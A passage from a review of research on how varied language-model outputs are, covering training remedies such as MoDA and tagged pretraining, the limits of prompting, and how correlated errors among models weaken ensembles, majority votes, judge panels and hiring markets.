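which is half the cosine distance to the closest of the other five answers. Using the closest answer stops one outlier from making five near-copies look varied. Further penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

The same paper compared both methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average embedding distance on four benchmarks for creative writing and scientific ideas, and average accuracy on seven general tests.

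| Version | Distance, no reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Distance, with reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.164 | 62.9% | 0.174 | 75.8% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% | 0.218 | 71.7% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 0.695 | 76.8% |

MoDA's answers were 77% farther apart than those of the untrained model with the same role instructions, so the instructions alone don't explain its variety. A version trained only for diversity scored higher on variety, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

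The accuracy gain without reasoning is less impressive than it looks because two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, account for about five-sixths of it, and DivPO also improved on both. Accuracy is also weak evidence of the quality of the varied answers, since the models were tested without a role.

The benchmarks that scored the varied answers themselves gave mixed results. Without reasoning, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench but fell slightly on both scientific benchmarks. With reasoning, it fell on all three, including from 4.90 to 3.39 on NoveltyBench. On prompts held out from the Hivemind collection, the average distance with reasoning reached 0.909, which is large enough that some answers may have drifted off topic. The paper reports no quality score for them.

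MoDA rewards differences between roles, not variety within a role. A user who always chooses role 3 may keep getting the same answer, and one who omits the role gets the model's standard behaviour. That default suits factual questions, but its answers still lack variety. *PRISM* (2026) also trains models to produce variety on demand, partly to help later reinforcement learning, which stalls when all sampled attempts repeat one solution.

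Neither DivPO nor MoDA rewards a model for differing from other models. *Forty Shades of Blue* plots MoDA's metaphors about time beside those of 23 other models, and MoDA's cover a wider area. But a two-dimensional plot of embeddings is weak evidence that the ideas differ, for the reasons given in the section on open-ended prompts.

### Keeping the variety of pretraining

The most demanding remedy changes both pretraining and fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues separate choosing what to write about from writing it. During pretraining, they place short tags before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and a response, but training ignores errors on the tags. The model therefore learns to write a good response for given tags without becoming more likely to generate the tags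 in the fine-tuning data. The finished model first generates tags, then an answer that fits them.

Springer and colleagues trained three sizes of model this way and measured the entropy of eight features of their stories.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With tags | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
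| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% is the best of the three. Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every size. The stories were also more varied at a given level of judged quality.

The method can't easily restore variety to an existing model. When the researchers added tags only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, much closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method, so a developer would have to repeat pretraining to get the full benefit. The models are also very small by current standards, and none went through preference optimization or reinforcement learning, which might narrow the choice of tags again. The study did not compare different models' answers with each other.

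### Whether prompting is enough

An earlier version of the Hivemind paper, which Schaeffer and colleagues quote, concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". They object that the failure of one sampler doesn't show whether changing prompts would work, and that the paper never showed that any change in training would help. Jiang and colleagues now call training "another crucial component" alongside sampling and prompting, and argue that users shouldn't have to choose the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can reword prompts or add a system prompt without involving the user.

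The training studies now supply some of the missing evidence, since both MoDA and the tagging method made small models' output substantially more varied. There is also evidence that prompting has limits. Springer and colleagues asked released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to brainstorm first or to write several stories at once. Both approaches increased variety, but neither restored it to the level of the base models. Part of the base models' variety, however, comes from poor answers.

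Prompting and training also overlap more than the argument suggests. Without its tags, the 2.5-billion-parameter tagged model scored 7.01, barely above ordinary SFT, and MoDA needs its role instructions. Both methods train the model to respond strongly to a varied cue, but something must still supply that cue. Rewording the prompt or asking for a list is a sensible first step for someone who wants more varied drafts today. Developers have a reason to change training if they want variety by default, or more of it than prompts can recover.

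### How wider models become interchangeable

Suppose one model always answers A and another always answers B. A remedy moves both towards the same broad distribution $r$, which gives A, B, C and D equal probability. If each model moves a fraction $w$ of the way, its new distribution is

$$q_m=(1-w)\,p_m+w\,r.$$

Subtracting one model's new distribution from the other's cancels $r$ and leaves $(1-w)(p_1-p_2)$. The squared distance between the models is therefore multiplied by $(1-w)^2$, so moving both models halfway to $r$ ($w = 1/2$) reduces it by three-quarters.

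| Stage | Average entropy (bits) | Pooled entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway | 1.55 | 1.81 | 0.26 |
| Fully widened | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The models end up interchangeable even though average and pooled variety rise at every stage, so someone who reported only those measures would conclude that the remedy worked. Most users would still be better off, because either model now offers four answers instead of one. But people who consult a second model for an idea the first one lacks would lose out, because a good fifth answer that $r$ leaves out would be missing from every model.

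Several of these remedies could have a common target of this kind. Verbalized sampling and the tagging method are meant to recover the variety of pretraining text, and companies' pretraining texts overlap. DivPO is meant to give all high-reward answers similar probabilities, so developers whose reward models give high scores to the same answers would push their models towards the same distribution. The outputs of models trained with MoDA might also vary in the same way if the models shared a reward model and embeddings.

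Models can widen without becoming alike. If each model instead added an answer that the other lacks, the pool would become just as varied and the models would still have no answers in common.

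## Remedies that keep models different from one another

Asking several models gives more variety than asking one when each model tends to repeat a different answer. In Parikh's one-word answers, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese every time and most other models named cheddar, so asking one of those models adds an answer that rerunning Claude Fable 5 would not. If the models share one distribution of answers, however, four answers have the same expected variety whether they come from four models or from one.

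### Sixteen models on the same case

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, August 2026) measured the gain on a task with no single right answer. Sixteen models from ten families read 15 invented psychotherapy cases and wrote a formulation of each, which is an explanation of the client's difficulties. The prompt asked them to commit to a reading based on one or more of ten therapeutic frameworks. Each model ran 30 times on each case at a temperature of 0.4, which produced 7,082 usable formulations in total.

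For each run, they embedded the models' formulations and computed the Vendi Score, or effective number of answers (see the section on metrics). The average across runs was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for sets of sixteen formulations of one case by a single model. The single-model sets mixed different orderings of the framework list, while all the models in a run saw the same order. This makes the 1.43 somewhat too high, so the true gain from using several models is at least 0.26.

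A low Vendi Score doesn't mean that the texts contain few ideas. Sixteen texts with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair would score 1.76, whatever they meant. The cases written to allow several readings scored no higher than the others. Either the score misses differences of interpretation or those cases were less open than intended, which nobody had independently checked.

The comparison with a single model is more useful, though the size of the difference depends on the scale. The panel's score is only 18% higher, but if all pairs within each set were equally similar, the scores would correspond to average distances of about 0.09 for the panel and 0.06 for the single model. The panel's formulations would then be about 1.6 times as far apart, which is close to the 1.7 to 1.8 times found for pooled answers in the section on open-ended prompts.

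Vega-Barbas and colleagues measured each model's divergence in a run by subtracting its average similarity to the other models from 1. GPT-4o was the most divergent model in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three models, but in only 20% in the panel of sixteen. Some of that drop is expected, because chance alone would put a given model first in a third of runs with three models and in about 6% with sixteen. But GPT-4o also fell to third place, behind Ministral 14B (35%) and Llama 3.3 70B (28%), which were not in the smaller panel. The measure depends on which other models are in the panel, so a model that stood out in one panel may add little to another. Size did not predict divergence in the four same-family pairs, since the smaller model was more divergent in two and the larger one in the other two.

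### Dividing a fixed number of answers

Adding a model usually means taking fewer answers from the best one. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* tested this trade-off with 18 open models and a budget of 50 answers per prompt. Its score is the total quality of all the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total.

| Source of the 50 answers | Everyday requests | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|
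| Best model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| Two best models overall, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| Best model for each prompt, chosen with hindsight | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Splitting the budget between two models helped slightly on one set of prompts and hurt slightly on the other. These were the two strongest models individually, so the test doesn't show how a pair chosen for its differences would perform. Matching the model to the prompt looks more promising, but the hindsight figures are too optimistic because the highest of 18 noisy scores is partly luck. A trained router, which picks a model from the prompt alone, reached 26.3% on everyday requests. Its gain on the curated prompts, which it had not trained on, was too small to distinguish from chance.

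Even a large pool of models can miss answers that people give. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) measured how many human answers to three open-ended tasks were close to at least one model's answer. Models added to the pool later came close to few human answers that the earlier ones had missed. The whole pool covered fewer human answers than a fixed-size sample of other people did.

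### What a majority vote can and can't fix

On questions with a right answer, people combine models to remove errors, usually by majority vote. Suppose three models answer two-option questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104.$$

The result changes completely if the errors overlap differently.

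| How the errors fall | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same question | 0% |
| Independently | 10.4% |
| Always all three together | 20% |
| Always exactly two together | 30% |

In the last case, exactly two of the three models fail on 30% of questions, and each pair accounts for a third of those questions. Each model is still wrong only 20% of the time, but voting gives worse results than using any one model.

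More models don't necessarily solve the problem. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, treat a model as failing when a hidden score falls below a threshold. If every model has error rate $e$ and the hidden scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the error rate of even the best way of combining unlimited models can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

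where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On medical questions, they estimated an average $\rho$ of 0.55 among 12 models. With that correlation and a 20% error rate, the limit is 12.8%, so an unlimited number of such models would do worse than three independent ones.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member when the models' errors are independent. If three models fail independently on 10%, 30% and 30% of questions, the majority is wrong on 13.2%, more often than the best model alone. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tried all 4,060 trios from a set of 30 models on a multiple-choice test. The vote beat the best member in only 10.0% of trios, or 18.7% when Kim identified the best member on separate questions. Some of these failures must come from unequal accuracy. But among trios of similar accuracy, those with more shared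 errors gained less from voting (a rank correlation of −0.43), so shared errors matter too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper treats as knowledge that the group has but voting can't recover. That is weak evidence of knowledge, because on four-option questions at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

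Developers also use panels of models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have errors with average correlation $\bar\phi$, their average error varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

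independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Yet even when at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges counted as only 2.67.

On the first task, the panel of nine judges scored 72.0%, about the same as the best judge's 71.8%. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But someone without an answer key can't know which judge is best. The average judge on the first task scored 67.5%, so the panel protected users against picking a poor one. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when any of them disagreed. If their errors were independent, a unanimous panel would almost never be wrong.

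### A labour market with one model or many

Kim and colleagues extended their hiring simulation, in which firms interviewed the top quarter of their rankings, to a market where people accept jobs. It had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. Applicants ranked the firms at random, and firms ranked the applicants in one of five ways:

- every firm used the same model
- each firm used a random model from one company
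- each firm used one of the latest models from five companies
- each firm used a random model from the whole set of 20
- each firm ranked applicants at random

The software then found a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The researchers averaged the results over 1,500 markets.

Hired applicants got firms they liked more when all 30 firms used the same model, and this benefit shrank as the firms' rankings became more independent. This is because the top applicant on a shared ranking can choose any firm, the next can choose any of the remaining 29, and so on. With random preferences, the average hired applicant gets roughly their third choice. If firms rank independently, their offers go to more people, and fewer applicants can choose among several.

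Only the people who are hired get this benefit. All 30 jobs are filled either way, but when the firms share one ranking of applicants, the 30 people at the bottom have no chance at any firm. The benefit also depends on applicants wanting different firms. If they all ranked the firms in the same order, the average hired applicant would get a firm in the middle of that order whichever models the firms used.

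A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. With one shared model, they were only about twice as likely. This may be fairer to people who have little time to apply, but it also means that sending more applications does little to help someone with a bad score.

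Among the four settings that used language models, firms were least likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest when they all shared a single model. Firms did best with the latest models, even though these were more correlated than randomly chosen ones. A firm that picks a weaker model to be different may therefore hire weaker applicants. The share of applicants who got no interview differed little among the settings with several models, so diversifying across companies did little to prevent exclusion.

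### Choosing models by the errors they share

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, but a developer can measure how much their errors overlap, using the methods in the section on questions with a right answer. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. Some of that drop came from having fewer judges, but the average correlation also rose, from 0.39 to about 0.44, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. The three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies. However, the panel contained only two pairs from the same company, so these results can't show how much sharing a developer usually matters.

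Turkmen and colleagues tested a method for selecting models that accounts for overlap in their answers. It starts with the model whose answers are most informative about the truth, then repeatedly picks the model that adds the most information beyond what the selected models' answers already give. A strong model that gives the same answers as those already selected adds little, and so does an unusual model that is mostly wrong.

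On medical questions recast as true or false, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On a general knowledge test, six models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. These gains are small. In one representative run, the best single model was wrong on 16.9% of the medical questions, so adding four models lowered the error rate by roughly half a percentage point. Another method that penalized similar answers more heavily did worse because it selected weak models.

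This approach needs questions with known answers that resemble the intended use. The researchers used 80% of their questions to estimate the overlap and to learn which answer was usually right for each pattern of votes. They also prove that when errors are independent, the most accurate models are always the best choice, so the extra work helps only if overlap varies between models. Donghwan Kim's results also suggest that expectations should be modest, since shared error was only slightly better than chance at identifying which trios would beat their best member.

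Developers without an answer key might instead compare the models' ordinary writing. Tieman and Markou found that models farther apart in compression distance tend to share fewer errors, but they leave open whether an ensemble of distant models would perform better.

### Varying what models learn from

Selection can only use differences that already exist. Developers could create more by training models on different data, teachers, preferences or stated values, which the section on how models come to agree discusses. The evidence for each is uneven.

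Training models on **different data** has been tested to some extent. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) randomly divided a fixed set of training data among increasing numbers of language models and followed them through ten rounds of self-training. Groups with more models performed better in the long run, and relying on a single model sped up the decline. The experiment measured performance during model collapse, so it doesn't show that the models' answers to open-ended requests became more different. Each model also received a random sample of the same material, whereas a developer could choose sources that differ systematically.

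Cohen and colleagues examine in theory how training classifiers on separate data affects the chance that they all wrongly reject the same person. If a classifier trained on one random sample wrongly rejects a particular person with probability $q$, then $t$ classifiers trained on separate samples will all reject that person with probability $q^t$. With $q=0.05$ and three samples, that is about 0.01%.

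Retraining on the same sample with new random choices gives a weaker guarantee. It applies when changing the sample, while keeping the random choices fixed, alters the prediction for that person with probability at most $\rho$. For $q$ below one half, the chance that all $k$ classifiers fail is then at most

$$(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for all but a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of samples. With $q=0.05$, $\rho=0.01$ and three runs, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Training methods with such a low $\rho$ also need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate samples when only a few classifiers are required.

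No training method can make up for information that is missing from all the data. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to $\gamma$ requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor that grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$. For example, if a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample must include about 460 people to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%, and about 690 to reduce it to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 230 more people.

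Dividing an existing dataset doesn't avoid this drawback. Five classifiers trained on separate samples of 100 people are as likely to all miss the group as one classifier trained on all 500, and each is far more likely to miss it than that single classifier. Dividing the data can help with other errors. When some rule in the chosen class is perfectly accurate, two classifiers trained on separate halves have a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than one classifier trained on everything and used twice. These results cover yes-or-no classification, and training objectives that directly penalize shared errors remain future work.

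Training models on the outputs of **different teacher models** has been tested only indirectly as a way to keep them different. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that copies of Qwen2.5 trained this way were easy to tell apart, though they may have differed only in style. Nobody has tested whether using different teachers also changes which ideas the models produce most often.

**Different preferences and stated values** can change a model's default answers. Dierking and colleagues showed this by training copies of one model towards opposite cultural values, but the one-sided training also made the models less steerable. No one has tested whether using different groups of real raters, or different written principles, would keep commercial models different from one another. A developer who tries this should check that each model can still adopt other views when a user asks.

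### When models should agree

Some agreement is worth keeping, because making models disagree about a correct answer only adds errors. Nor is there any benefit in a hiring model that differs from other models by favouring unqualified applicants. Jain and colleagues therefore adjust their request for variety to the type of task, which made a single model's answers more varied where variety was useful and preserved agreement where it was not. The same principle applies across models, though they did not test that.

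There is also a case for shared norms, such as refusing to help with fraud. If four models each refuse a request 90% of the time and their decisions are independent, someone who tries all four has a 34% chance of getting help from at least one. Independent decisions thus give a fraudster more chances, just as they do a job applicant. This argument is strongest for rules that almost everyone accepts. On contested questions, a shared norm can lead models to give millions of people the same side of a dispute.

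The table applies to tasks where variety is welcome. "Distance between models" means the distance between the centre of one model's answers and the centre of another's, which removes most of the effect of each model's own repetition.

| Diagnosis | Distance within each model | Distance between models | What to do | What adds little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and different | Large | Large | Choose models for quality and cost; ask again or switch for more ideas | Further diversification |
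| Varied but interchangeable | Large | Small | Ask one good model again; developers can vary training sources (mostly a proposal) | Paying for more models |
| Repetitive but different | Small | Large | Ask several models; widen each one without moving them all towards the same answers | Asking the same model again |
| Repetitive and alike | Small | Small | Reword the request or ask for a list, then measure the distance between models again; developers can also vary training sources | Asking again or switching models with the same prompt |
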